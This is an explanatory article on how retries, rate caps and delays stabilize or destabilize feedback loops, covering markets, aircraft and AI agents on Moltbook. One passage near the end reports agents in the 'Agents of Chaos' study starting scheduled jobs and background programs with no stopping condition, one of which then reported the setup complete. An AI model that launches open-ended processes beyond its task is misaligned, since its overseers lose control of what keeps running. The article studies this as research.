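Exponential backoff, a common way to restrain retries, makes a client wait longer after each failure, usually twice as long as before. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff spreads out short spikes but does not help in a long overload if many clients act independently. If a million customers each visit a website once a day, delaying their repeated clicks does not reduce the number of clicks. The postponed retries can also form a hidden queue that the system must clear before it recovers.

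Backoff does reduce work when a few clients each send requests one at a time, because a client waiting to retry also delays its next new request. Similarly, waiting reduces the work done by an agent that handles one task at a time, but not by one that starts a parallel process for every message.

A retry budget limits the number of retries instead of their timing. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) favours a version in which each successful call adds, for example, a tenth of a token to a limited store, and each retry uses a whole token. With three retries per request and no budget, a server that fails every call receives four times its normal load. With the budget, failed calls add no tokens, so the retries stop when the store is empty.

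Once the stored tokens are gone, retries cannot exceed a tenth of the successful calls, so the load is at most 1.1 times normal. A server with a capacity of 1,000 would then be safe up to a load of about 909 under the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, compared with 250 with three unrestricted retries.

A retry budget works less well when many small clients each keep their own. Brooker simulated the same total traffic from 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, each starting with a full budget. With more clients, the budgets ran down too slowly, and the system behaved more like one with unrestricted retries. Clients could share a budget, but they would have to find and communicate with each other.

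A newer model seems to contradict Brooker on backoff. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and received 30 new ones. Clients resent each unanswered request every four steps, without limit. A long enough surge started a permanent retry storm, and the researchers found that exponential backoff eliminated it.

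Spare capacity explains the difference. If P requests are waiting and each retries every four steps, they produce P/4 retries per step. The server has room for only five retries per step, so it can keep up only if P is below 20. Doubling the wait between retries to eight steps raises that limit to 40, and further doublings raise it above any fixed backlog. The spare capacity acts like decay between rounds, and backoff does not slow it. In the long overloads that Brooker describes, there is no spare capacity, so waiting longer does not help.

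Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server handle first requests before retries, which does not make clients wait longer. In a retry storm, much of the server's work goes into repeats of requests it has already answered. Their general rule is to delay actions that destabilize other parts of a system until the stabilizing actions have finished. The order of actions can therefore affect stability even if their number stays the same.

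### Attempts that multiply across layers

Retries become far more dangerous when services call other services. Suppose a request passes through five layers, each of which tries its call to the next up to three times, and the service below them is down. The first layer makes three calls, each of which causes three more at the second layer, so the bottom service receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 attempts for a single request. Even a small limit at each layer allows many attempts in total because the limits multiply, much as the reaction factors around a loop do.

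Longer waits between attempts spread the 243 attempts over more time. Retrying in only one layer cuts them to three. According to a summary by the software company Lumigo (2019), Amazon usually retries operations that use few resources at a single point, and AWS's developer tools have included a token bucket since 2016. If all five layers had budgets of one retry per ten successes, the long-run load on the bottom service could rise by a factor of at most 1.1^5, or about 1.6.

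The same multiplication can occur when a language-model agent delegates a task to a second agent, which delegates part of it to a third. If each agent tries a failing step three times, the third agent makes 27 attempts.

### Capped traffic and uncapped states

Whether a cap ends growth also depends on what is growing. If it is the number of messages, a cap on messages per hour limits it directly. Suppose a platform allows 100 messages an hour, each message triggers 1.25 replies on average, and people add 10 new messages an hour. Once traffic reaches the cap, each hour's 100 messages trigger 125 replies. With the 10 new messages, that makes 135, of which only 100 can be sent.

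If the platform drops the excess at random, traffic stays at 100 an hour and about a quarter of the people's own messages are lost. If it queues the excess, the backlog grows by 35 messages an hour. After a day, 840 messages are waiting, and a new one takes more than eight hours to go out. The loop doesn't die out in either case, because its underlying branching ratio is still 1.25. A retry storm ends up in a similar state, with the server fully busy and almost no useful work done.

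A cap on actions doesn't limit how far a price can drift, because each action multiplies the mispricing. Suppose a group of trading programs shares a limit of 100 actions an hour, and each action increases a mispricing by 2%. If they use the full limit, the mispricing grows about sevenfold every hour (1.02^100 ≈ 7.2), but someone who monitors only the number of trades sees a flat line.

The number of agents that hold a false belief lies between these two cases, because messages add converts instead of multiplying them. Xie and colleagues fitted a 0.37 chance of passing a claim on and a 0.025 chance of dropping it. Suppose that a round lasts an hour and that the whole platform may send 100 messages an hour, each carrying the claim to one reader. At most 37 agents an hour then adopt the claim, while 2.5% of those who hold it drop it. The two flows balance at about 1,480 agents on a platform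 with a million, which is less than 0.2% of the total, and at about 600 on a platform with 1,000.

This limit depends on how many agents read each message. If 50 agents read each one, the same cap lets the claim reach about 69,000 of a million agents. The cap also has to cover the whole platform, because under per-agent limits each agent that adopts the claim adds messages, and the claim spreads exponentially again.

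## When a rate cap makes a loop less stable

The caps described so far either stabilized a loop or only slowed its growth. A cap can also make a loop less stable, and the loops most at risk are those in which agents correct an error instead of amplifying it. Such a loop usually settles if the corrections are small and frequent. When a cap makes corrections less frequent, agents may make each one larger or act on older information, which can make the loop overshoot in widening swings.

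### Catching up after a longer wait

Some programs aim for a steady pace instead of a fixed step. Suppose a trading program corrects a mispricing at a rate of k = 0.5 per hour. For every hour since its last trade, it trades enough to remove half of the mispricing it now sees. After one hour it removes half, and after three hours it removes one and a half times the mispricing, which leaves an error in the opposite direction. In general, a wait of T multiplies the error by

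1 − kT

| Time between corrections | Factor per round | An error of 100 over the next four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 hours | −0.5 | −50, 25, −12.5, 6.25 |
| 4 hours | −1 | −100, 100, −100, 100 |
| 5 hours | −1.5 | −150, 225, −338, 506 |

The error dies out only if T, the time between trades, is below 2/k, which is four hours here. A cap of one trade every two hours would be ideal, while a cap of one every five hours makes the error five times as large within 20 hours. T therefore has a maximum set by catching up, as well as a minimum set by decay between rounds.

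The program wrongly treats the error it sees at the end of the wait as if it had been correcting that error all along. If it traded continuously, the mispricing would shrink as it traded, and five hours would remove 1 − e^(−2.5), or 92%, of it. A program that used this formula could never overshoot, whatever the cap. It would be using a form of partial adjustment, in which an agent moves only a fraction of the way to its target.

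Control engineers call the longest safe wait the maximum sampling interval. *Data-driven analysis and control of continuous-time systems under aperiodic sampling* (Berberich, Wildhagen and colleagues, 2020) calculates lower bounds on it from noisy measurements, without a model of the system. An operator who cannot inspect the agents' rules would need a method like this.

The maximum interval shrinks as more agents adjust to each other. If two agents each move towards the other's position at 0.5 per hour, a round multiplies the distance between them by 1 − 2kT, so the limit falls from four hours to two. If each of ten agents moves towards each of the others at that rate, the limit is 24 minutes. A cap that is harmless for a pair of agents can therefore destabilize a larger group with the same rules. *Sampled-Data Consensus over Random Networks* (2015) finds that when connections between agents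 change at random, there is a finite interval beyond which no possible pattern of connections reduces their disagreement in a round.

Catching up does not have this effect on a purely reinforcing loop, where the cap still slows the growth. If an agent adds kT times the deviation instead of subtracting it, one five-hour round multiplies the deviation by 3.5, while five hourly rounds multiply it by 7.6.

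### Corrections that arrive late

A cap can also make agents act on old information. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) considers a language model that adjusts the settings of a physical system. Because the model takes time to answer, each setting is based on an earlier state, and it stays in force until the next answer. If the model takes one minute and a cap allows one call an hour, the information behind the current setting is between one and 61 minutes old. Du and Chan recommend using the model only to supervise a faster, proven controller. They expect the remaining error to grow with the time between calls, but they present this as a design template, not a theorem.

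A simple equation for delayed correction is

x_(t+1) = a · x_t − β · x_(t−δ)

Here x_t is the error at step t, and a is the share of it that would remain after one step without correction. The correction has strength β and responds to the error from δ steps earlier. With a = 1 and no delay, the equation reduces to x_(t+1) = (1 − β) · x_t. This is the catching-up rule with β in place of kT, and it is stable for β below 2.

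Delay lowers that limit. For a close to 1, the limit is 2 · sin(π / (4δ + 2)), and a loop at the limit takes 4δ + 2 steps to complete a full oscillation.

| Age of the information (δ) | Largest stable correction (β) | Steps per full swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |

With β = 0.7 and current information, an error of 100 falls to 30, then 9, then 2.7. If the information is two steps old and the error has stood at 100 for a while, the error goes to 30, −40, −110 and −131, because the agent is still responding to an error it has already removed. The next peaks are 156 and −182. Decay outside the loop gives some protection because a smaller a raises the limit on β, which is 0.78 for a = 0.5 at a delay of two steps.

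Whether a cap raises or lowers δ depends on whom it slows. Suppose agents exchange messages every hour and a fact-checker needs three hours per claim, so δ is 3. Capping the agents at one message every three hours reduces δ to 1 and raises the limit from 0.445 to 1. A cap that makes the fact-checker's corrections queue raises δ and lowers the limit. Slowing the correcting agents can therefore make their corrections a source of instability, as well as weakening decay as described in the previous section.

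### Slow verifiers among language-model agents

*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies the delayed equation to groups of agents whose errors a verifier corrects. Each agent's belief is a number. In every round, the agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, while the verifier pushes them towards the truth based on their error δ rounds earlier. If influence between agents is equally strong in both directions, the system splits into separate patterns of error, each following the equation with its own a. When a is between 0 and 1 for every pattern, the slowest-fading one sets the limit on the verifier's strength.

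If the agents also read each other's messages with the same delay, the sum of the debate and verification strengths must stay below the limit. Late messages can cause divergence even without a verifier. In one of Itkin's examples, debate removes 74% of a disagreement per round if messages are current, but if they are two rounds old, the disagreement swings back and forth and grows by about 5% a round.

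Itkin first checked the threshold in a simulation of eight agents, with a verifier whose push levelled off for large errors. At delays of one, two and three rounds, oscillation began within about 2% of the predicted strength. The simulation confirms the mathematics but does not test how language models behave.

The next experiment used real models. Three agents repeatedly estimated the answer to a numeric question, and a program with access to the answer gave each agent a suggestion. The suggestion was the agent's current estimate minus half of its error, where the error was either current or five rounds old. The agents were instructed to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge. This correction strength of 0.5 is well below the stability limit of 2 for current information but above the limit of 0.285 for a delay of five rounds.

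Six models each worked through eight questions three times. With old information, the estimates of five models swung to both sides of the true answer in 96–100% of runs, compared with 0–4% with current information. The sixth, Mistral-Nemo, did so in 58% of runs with old information and 0% with current information. Old information also significantly increased the spread of the error in five of the six models, and the typical spread in Qwen3.6-35B rose almost fivefold.

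The experiment shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction and produce the swings that the equation predicts. Itkin says it does not show that ordinary fact-checking follows such an equation, because his program imposed the equation. Each run recorded only 22 states, too few to show that the swings would persist. The comparison was also exploratory, because the original plan counted only runs in which the estimates moved by a minimum amount, and two of the models had no such runs with current information.

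A larger study with factual questions found no clear effect from delayed checking. Itkin gave 400 questions to groups of three agents, who also read answers from four peers that were always wrong. A verifier running on the same model checked the agents' answers either at once or five rounds late. The agents often declined to answer, and the delay could have raised or lowered the variability of errors, depending on how those refusals are counted. When Itkin treated refusals as a separate category, the estimated effect of delay on fluctuations in the share of wrong answers was close to zero, with intervals that included both increases and decreases. He does not conclude that delay is harmless.

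One reason for the difference may be that correcting an estimate can push it too far the other way, whereas a claim cannot be corrected past the truth. A late correction to a claim that an agent has already dropped changes nothing. Itkin shows that in a simple model an error that cannot go below zero falls to zero and stays there, provided nothing pushes it back up. If faulty agents keep pushing it up, the error can still cycle, as in the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1. Late correction therefore seems more dangerous for prices, quantities and estimates than for matters of fact.

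### Rate limits in aircraft

Aviation has the best-documented cases of a loss of control accompanied by a limit on the speed of correction. A pilot and an aircraft form a feedback loop because the pilot moves the stick in response to the aircraft's motion, and the stick changes that motion. The actuators that turn the control surfaces have a maximum speed. This limit is in degrees per second rather than actions per hour, but it also restricts how much correction gets through in a given time.

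The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) explains why a limit on actuator speed can catch a pilot by surprise. For small commands, the control surface follows the stick with a short delay, as if there were no limit. A slightly larger command keeps the actuator at full speed for most of each swing, and the surface falls far behind. The aircraft suddenly responds late, which can cause a pilot-induced oscillation, in which each correction drives the next swing.

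In one test, engineers reduced the maximum speed of an F-14's tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second to find out whether a pilot could still refuel in flight. The aircraft handled well until it was about five feet from the tanker's refuelling basket. On contact it began to oscillate so violently that it finished above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. In a second test, the pilot's stick movements tripled in the seconds before contact, when he switched from following the tanker to aiming at the basket. A JAS 39 fighter crashed during a public display in Stockholm after its actuators reached their limits and the delay between the pilot's stick and the aircraft's pitch response grew from under 100 milliseconds to around 800.

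These cases do not prove that the rate limits alone caused the instability. The National Research Council writes that how rate limiting causes severe oscillations is neither well documented nor well understood. In the oscillation that ended with a YF-22 hitting the runway in 1992, the tail moved at maximum speed almost throughout, but the trigger was an automatic change in how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. Mitchell, Kish and Seo tested seven rate limits in flight for *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* (1998). Aircraft designed to resist oscillation mostly coped with even the strictest limit, but an unstable design that depended on automatic corrections could diverge rapidly once it reached the limit.

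Engineers at Saab put a rate limiter in the flight software of the JAS 39 to protect its hydraulics. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996) report that such a limiter drastically reduces the stability margin when it takes effect, and they propose a way to compensate for the lag it adds.

A cap on agents can create the same kind of sudden delay if it queues corrections. Suppose a platform allows 100 corrections an hour, rounds last an hour, and each correction has a strength β of 0.5. On an ordinary day corrections go out at once, and the loop is stable. If a large disturbance puts 300 corrections in the queue, a new one waits three hours. The limit on β then falls to 0.445, so the same corrections widen the error. Tests with small disturbances would not reveal the problem.

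### Larger actions

A cap on the number of actions may lead agents to put more into each one, which can cancel the benefit of decay between rounds. Suppose that a deviation halves every day when the agents leave it alone, and that the agents react every eight hours with a gain of 1.1. About 79% of a deviation survives the wait, so the gain including decay is 0.87 and the loop settles. If a cap then allows one action a day, half survives, and the gain falls to 0.55 as long as the agents react as before. If they triple their orders because they have had three times as long to accumulate them, the gain rises to 1.65 and the loop becomes unstable. Even doubling their orders would make it unstable, with a gain of 1.1. If orders keep growing in proportion to the wait, the loop would stabilize again only if the cap made agents wait more than about three and a half days between actions.

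Stock markets offer some evidence on whether actions do grow. Until 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange collected orders for a fixed interval and then executed them together at a single price. In *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*, Twu and Wang (2017) studied the exchange's reduction of this interval from 25 to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014. The average trade was about 70,000 shares with 20-second intervals and about 26,000 with 5-second ones. But each auction produces at most one recorded trade, which pools all participants' orders, so the figures show that more shares traded per auction when the interval was longer and only suggest that individual traders placed larger orders.

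Twu and Wang read them as support for a theory that traders act less aggressively when they can trade more often. In *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume*, Tseng examined two of the same reforms and found that institutional investors became more aggressive as auctions became more frequent.

Larger orders also don't necessarily move prices further. In *Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions*, Du and Zhu find in a model that infrequent trading makes the market deeper in each period, so it can absorb more before the price moves. In an earlier version, they emphasized that slow trading leads traders to bid more aggressively. If orders and depth both double, the price moves as far as before and the gain does not change. In the model in *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), trading at intervals reduces an order's effect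 on the price, but only intervals of about five minutes to an hour make a substantial difference.

The effects on volatility are mixed. After adjusting for market conditions, Twu and Wang found that volatility rose slightly when the interval fell from 25 to 20 seconds and declined slightly with the next two cuts. In March 2020 the exchange replaced auctions during the trading day with continuous matching. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones to separate the effects of the switch from those of the start of the pandemic. They found that trading costs, volume and volatility rose after the switch. This is evidence against a general rule that slower trading is less stable. The Taiwanese data support the idea that a slower schedule concentrates trading, but not the idea that this made prices diverge.

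### Acting at the same moment

A cap can make a loop less stable by causing agents to act at the same time, even if no action gets larger. Suppose a cap lets each of ten agents correct an error once an hour, and each correction removes 20% of the error the agent sees. If the agents take turns, each one sees the effect of the earlier corrections, and 0.8^10, or 11%, of the error remains after an hour. If every quota renews on the hour and all ten agents act at once, they still comply with the cap, but their combined correction is 200% of the error, which turns an error of 100 into −100. With twelve agents acting at once, the error is multiplied by −1.4 each hour and the loop diverges.

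Taking turns also stabilizes the four Cournot firms described earlier, whose outputs diverged when they all responded at once. If each firm starts at 30 units, all four are within about four units of the equilibrium of 20 after two rounds.

Acting at the same time has the opposite effect in a reinforcing loop, where it limits growth. The 100 trading actions an hour in the previous section raised a mispricing about sevenfold because each one built on the last. If they had all reacted to the same initial value at once, the mispricing would only have tripled. To protect correcting agents, a platform can stagger when their quotas renew without changing the cap. Fixed windows can also lead to other kinds of bunching, such as traders rushing to act before an expected halt.

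### Signs of harm in the record

An operator can often tell from a loop's record whether a cap is making the loop less stable. The clearest sign is an error that alternates between too high and too low, with swings that widen after the operator tightens the cap. The operator can detect this without knowing the loop's resting value, because if the deviation from that value is multiplied by a constant factor each round, the change from one round to the next is multiplied by the same factor.

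Suppose a price recorded once per round runs 100, 130, 115, 122.5. The changes are 30, −15 and 7.5, so each change is −0.5 times the one before and the loop is settling. If the prices under a stricter cap run 100, 130, 85, 152.5, the changes are 30, −45 and 67.5. The factor is now −1.5, so the cap has made a stable loop diverge.

The record can also help predict when the loop will become unstable. If agents catch up in proportion to the wait, a factor of −0.5 at three hours implies k = (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 per hour, so the loop would become unstable at intervals longer than four hours. Very different values of k at two intervals would show that the agents follow some other rule.

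Stale information produces slower swings. With a delay of two rounds, the error changes sign about every five rounds, so the operator has to compare successive peaks instead of successive rounds. In a reinforcing loop, the changes keep the same sign. If a stricter cap doesn't alter the ratio of each round's change to the previous round's, it slows the loop without stabilizing it.

Random disturbances can produce any of these patterns for a few rounds, and a shock may coincide with the change of cap. To test whether the cap is responsible, the operator can relax it again and check whether the swings narrow. Recording the size and time of every action also helps. Fewer but larger actions suggest catching up, and many actions with the same timestamp suggest quotas that renew together. Swings of constant width don't rule out divergence, since a diverging loop also produces them once it reaches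 a hard limit.

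## Evidence that speed and gain vary separately

The case against relying on a rate cap assumes that agents react just as strongly when they react less often. The worked examples so far include this assumption because they set the gain and the round interval independently. Records from financial markets and AI agents show how the two have varied in practice, though hardly any come from a deliberate test of a cap.

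### A ratio that seemed to rise with automation

Stock-index futures provide a long record of a feedback loop that got faster. Filimonov and Sornette studied the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of large US companies, from January 1998 to August 2010. They used about 24 million changes in its mid-price, the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price.

The record shows when the price changed but not which change triggered which. They therefore inferred the branching ratio from the timing, in four steps:

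1. Assume that the changes follow the simple Hawkes process described earlier, in which reactions fade exponentially, and that outside news arrives at a constant rate.
2. For a given outside rate, strength of reaction and speed of fading, calculate how probable the recorded times are.
3. Choose the three values that make the record most probable.
4. Divide the strength of reaction by the speed of fading, which gives the branching ratio.

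They repeated this for short overlapping windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, because the outside rate drifts over longer periods. The ratio stayed around 0.3 until mid-2000, climbed to 0.6 by late 2002 and settled between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. At 0.3, a price change from outside leads to about 0.4 further changes on average, and at 0.75 it leads to three. Over the same years, high-frequency trading grew from under a tenth of US stock orders to an estimated 60% or more of trading. Filimonov and Sornette link the two trends.

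If these figures measure the gain, they weaken the argument about caps. Trading became faster and each event triggered more events, so slowing trading might lower the gain again.

The estimate could also have risen because there was more trading. To test this, Filimonov and Sornette kept the number of price changes on each day but scattered them at random times, which removes any clustering. The estimated ratio was far lower for the scattered data. In the original data, the ratio also held roughly steady through the trading day, while the number of price changes fell by almost half around lunchtime. The frequency of events can therefore change considerably with little change in the ratio.

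### The same market with a longer memory

Hardiman and colleagues examined the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found a ratio close to 1 throughout. Over that period, the shortest reaction time fell at roughly the pace at which computers improve. If it had halved every 18 months, the fastest reactions would have become about 650 times as fast over the fourteen years. The number of price changes hardly grew, and was about the same in 2009 as in 1999.

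The two teams disagree mainly because they assumed different patterns of reaction. With exponential fading, nearly all reactions arrive within a few multiples of one characteristic time. Hardiman and colleagues used a power law instead, in which many reactions arrive almost at once but some take hours or weeks. In a simplified version of their model, the share of reactions that arrive within a time W is

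1 − (s/W)^0.15

where s is the shortest reaction time. The table applies this to a window of 30 minutes.

| Shortest reaction time | Share of reactions within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 68% |
| 0.1 seconds | 77% |
| 0.01 seconds | 84% |
| 0.001 seconds | 88% |

Even if the true ratio is 1 in every row, a half-hour window contains a larger share of the reactions as they speed up. A short-memory model captures fewer reactions than the window contains, because a single decay rate cannot fit both the immediate and the late ones.

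To test this explanation, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial price changes with a ratio of exactly 1. They changed only the shortest reaction time, reducing it in line with the real data. For each two-month period, they took a 30-minute window from each of 100 artificial records and analysed it with Filimonov and Sornette's method. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily from 1998, much like the original result. Faster reactions alone can therefore produce an apparent rise in the gain.

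A simpler method gives the same answer. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, divide a record into equal windows, count the events in each and estimate the ratio as

1 − √(mean / variance)

The branching ratio can be estimated as 1 − √(mean/variance), using the mean and variance of the number of price changes per window. If the mean is 20, a variance of 20 gives a ratio of 0, as for independent events, and a variance of 500 gives 0.8. With 30-second windows, the estimate for the E-mini rises over the years, as Filimonov and Sornette found. If the window is halved every 18 months, the estimate stays roughly constant, and it approaches 1 if the initial window is long.

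Shrinking the window this way amounts to measuring time in rounds instead of seconds. A fixed number of seconds contained far more rounds in 2010 than in 1998, so more of each cascade fitted into it. The two teams agree that this short-term part of the reaction grew. Filimonov and Sornette had warned that their values were probably too low, because price changes from before a window can trigger changes inside it, and the model counts the triggered changes as outside news.

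### Doubts about a ratio of 1

The artificial data show that the rise in the ratio could be an illusion, but they do not prove that the true ratio was 1, because a long-memory model can overestimate it. If news arrives more often in some weeks than in others, events cluster in those weeks even if no event triggers another, and the model can count this clustering as slow reaction. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual pattern of activity within a day, but not for every such variation. Hardiman and Bouchaud say that the ratio of 1 holds only if the model describes the market exactly, and they suspect that real markets are more complicated.

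The estimated ratio depends heavily on the choice of model, even on identical data. Lallouache and Challet (2014), in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, analysed three months of euro-dollar trades from 2012, one hour at a time. The average ratio was 0.41 with a single speed of fading, 0.64 with two speeds, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with approximate power laws. The single-speed model fitted badly, and the two-speed model did best overall. For full days, the ratio was about 0.8, still below 1. No version fitted two consecutive days satisfactorily.

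Slow reactions could explain the higher ratio for longer periods, but so could slow changes in the outside rate. In *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, Herrera-Marín (2026) proves that a finite record often cannot separate the two. The proof removes the slowest reactions from a model and adds enough outside events to keep the average rate the same. This lowers the ratio, but the two models produce records that are almost impossible to tell apart.

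For ordinary estimates, halving the error takes four times as much data. Under Herrera-Marín's worst-case bound, it takes about 19 times as much if reactions fade as slowly as Hardiman and colleagues found for long delays.

An estimated ratio near 1 can also come from combining very different periods. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) simulated records in which the ratio was 0.65 except during one short episode, when it was 1.35. A standard model with a constant ratio gave a typical estimate of 0.96, although the ratio's average over time was 0.79. In 86% of the simulated records, a statistical test could not rule out a ratio of exactly 1. The variance formula cannot detect such an episode either, because it never gives a value above 1.

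This distinction affects when a cap is needed. A market with a constant ratio just below 1 amplifies every disturbance but always settles, whereas a market with brief episodes above 1 is usually well damped but occasionally runs away. A cap would have to act during those episodes. Sornette found an episode with a ratio above 1 in the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. One group of hospital patients infected an average of about 3.9 others each, while the ratio for people who fell ill from 28 May onwards was below 1. The usual measure, which is based on when new infections occur, did not fall below 1 until about two weeks later.

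During such an episode, activity grows at a rate equal to the reaction speed times the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. The growth rate alone therefore does not determine the ratio, just as it does not determine the gain of a price spiral. Sornette shows that a short record can show that the ratio is above 1, but not how far above, unless the reaction speed is known from elsewhere. The growth rate is also hard to estimate from one record. In a simulation with a true ratio of 1.10, three estimates from the same episode gave 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32.

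Part of the apparent triggering can also come from the way an exchange publishes its data. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded US stocks in 2016 and 2017. These stocks trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and a price move usually requires two of them to update their quotes. In the fraction of a millisecond between the updates, the combined national feed shows a temporary price, so it records two changes for a single price move. About half of all recorded changes were brief states of this or a similar kind. The model's estimate of triggering within one second was about three times as high with the raw data as it was after Lee removed these states.

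The E-mini trades on a single exchange, which rules out this error, but its data have a related problem. Exchanges bundle messages that arrive close together, and the bundles look like bursts. Filimonov and Sornette later showed that this bundling can create spurious signs of a ratio near 1. But Hardiman and Bouchaud point out that the same analysis supported their own result when it set the bundling aside and fitted the slower movements.

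Lee also finds that triggering in the cleaned data is stronger when the market is busier, whether comparing months, days or times within a day. This conflicts with the steady ratio that Filimonov and Sornette found within the trading day, and is the clearest sign in the market data that activity and gain can move together. It doesn't show which one drives the other. Busy periods may attract traders who react more strongly. If so, capping everyone's order rate might not weaken their reactions.

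### Recent speeds and sudden changes

In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) analysed more than a year of data packets for futures on the Nasdaq-100 share index. The branching ratio was about 0.80, and reactions faded over about 167 microseconds. For the E-mini in 2010, Hardiman and Bouchaud used a short-memory model and estimated a fading time of about 10 milliseconds, roughly 60 times as long. Filimonov and Sornette found a ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 for the same period, using a different fit to data with times rounded to the nearest second. The comparison does not point to a much higher ratio in the faster data, but it is only suggestive because the fits and contracts differ, Maciejewski counted packets instead of price changes, and all of these fits miss slow reactions.

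The ratio can also change within minutes, too quickly for changes in technology to explain. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the E-mini plunged after a large sell order set off a burst of automated trading. Filimonov and Sornette found that the ratio rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. On 27 April 2010, when Greece's and Portugal's credit ratings were cut, prices and trading volume moved by similar amounts, but the ratio stayed in its normal range. These estimates come from short windows and have all the weaknesses described above, and by Sornette's argument the ratio could have briefly exceeded 1 when the estimate was 0.95. The estimates suggest that strong reactions can appear and disappear while the speed of the trading programs stays much the same.

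None of these studies tests a rate cap. Computers made the markets faster, but trading costs, rules and strategies changed in the same years. A stronger reaction in one group of traders may also have offset a weaker one in another. Traders slowed by a rule may behave differently from traders who never had fast tools. The Taiwanese auction data offer weak evidence that they might send larger orders.

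The branching ratio also differs from the gain of a price deviation because it counts price changes in both directions, and a rise can trigger a fall that corrects it. Lee finds more such reversals than the fitted model can produce. A ratio near 1 therefore means that activity sustains itself, which can happen even if prices return to fair value.

### Fast replies and short threads on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, replies can be counted because each comment is linked to the post or comment it answers. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied about 223,000 comments from the first week after the site's January 2026 launch. Only 9.6% of comments received a direct reply. When a reply came, it took less than 4.55 seconds half of the time, and 98% of first replies arrived within five minutes.

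The counts also show how quickly a discussion dies out. A post with at least one comment received 5.57 direct comments on average. Each direct comment received an average of 0.153 replies, and each of those replies received 0.008. These two branching ratios give 5.57 + 0.85 + 0.01 = 6.43 comments per post, which is the observed average. Such a loop settles within seconds, and slowing it down would not make it more stable.

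In a sample of human discussions from six technical communities on Reddit in the same period, replies took much longer to arrive than on Moltbook, but comments received more of them on average. Of the Reddit comments, 36% received a reply, so the average was at least 0.36 replies per comment. The sample is small, and few of its threads are comparable to those on Moltbook. The two Amazon booksellers are a more extreme case, with one round a day and a gain of 1.27.

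Within Moltbook, gain varied separately from speed in one comparison but not in another. Comments by agents that a human owner had publicly claimed received replies about 2.2 times as often as comments by other agents, but the typical delay was nearly the same, at 4.42 and 4.59 seconds. Across topics, gain and speed rose together. In casual communities, 11% of comments got a reply, typically after 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.7% after 104 seconds in technical communities. A few very active programs that automatically answer casual posts could explain this pattern, but the data do not identify them.

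The low ratio may also partly reflect the platform's own limits. Eziz lists throttling by moderators, the site's ranking of comments, and agents that run on a schedule as possible explanations. If Moltbook blocked replies above a quota, the blocked replies lowered the measured ratio, as dropped messages do in any loop. The figure of 0.15 would then describe the agents and the platform's rules together, and the agents might reply more often without those rules. The comment archive also has a gap of nearly 42 hours, but the results barely change when Eziz uses only the data after it.

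An average of 0.15 does not rule out stronger reactions in places. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) searched 30 days of Moltbook activity for episodes in which several agents commented on or upvoted the same item almost simultaneously. Posts with such episodes attracted about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without them. Of the episodes, 98.33% ended within a day, but the study considered only those early in a post's life, which favours short ones. It did not measure the branching ratio or who was reacting to whom, and popular posts may simply attract simultaneous attention.

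### Two agents that kept talking

The nine-day relay between two agents in *Agents of Chaos* was slow but had a branching ratio of 1, well above Moltbook's. The exchange did not stay repetitive. The agents designed a coordination procedure and saved it as a reusable skill, and one of them, Flux, set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The researchers built this experiment after finding that a person had been driving an apparent runaway loop between two agents. The agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their alarmed owner took one of them down. In fact, someone had been prompting them to write more every few messages. The branching ratio was below 1, and these outside prompts kept the exchange going. It is also hard to distinguish outside influences from self-sustaining activity with statistical models of markets, where the outside source is much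 harder to find.

In another attempt to start a loop, a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing was changing. Ash found one such file, waited about three minutes, declared the file system stable and stopped. When the task was to monitor a file and update it with the time of the last check, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Whether the activity continued depended on whether the instructions implied an end, and how often the agents acted made little difference.

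These are single cases with agents that researchers were trying to provoke, so they show what can happen and not how often.

### Limits on passing messages on

After false rumours spread widely during elections in Brazil and India, WhatsApp lowered its forwarding limit to five people at a time. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect with an epidemic model and data from WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that such limits can delay the spread of messages considerably, but do not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

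This limit changes the gain as well as the speed, because fewer recipients means fewer people who can forward the message again. Suppose everyone who forwards a message would send it to 20 people without the limit. If 10% of recipients forward it, the branching ratio is 2, and a limit of five recipients cuts it to 0.5, so the message dies out. If 40% forward it, the limit cuts the ratio from 8 to 2. The message still spreads, but the number of new recipients doubles each round instead of growing eightfold.

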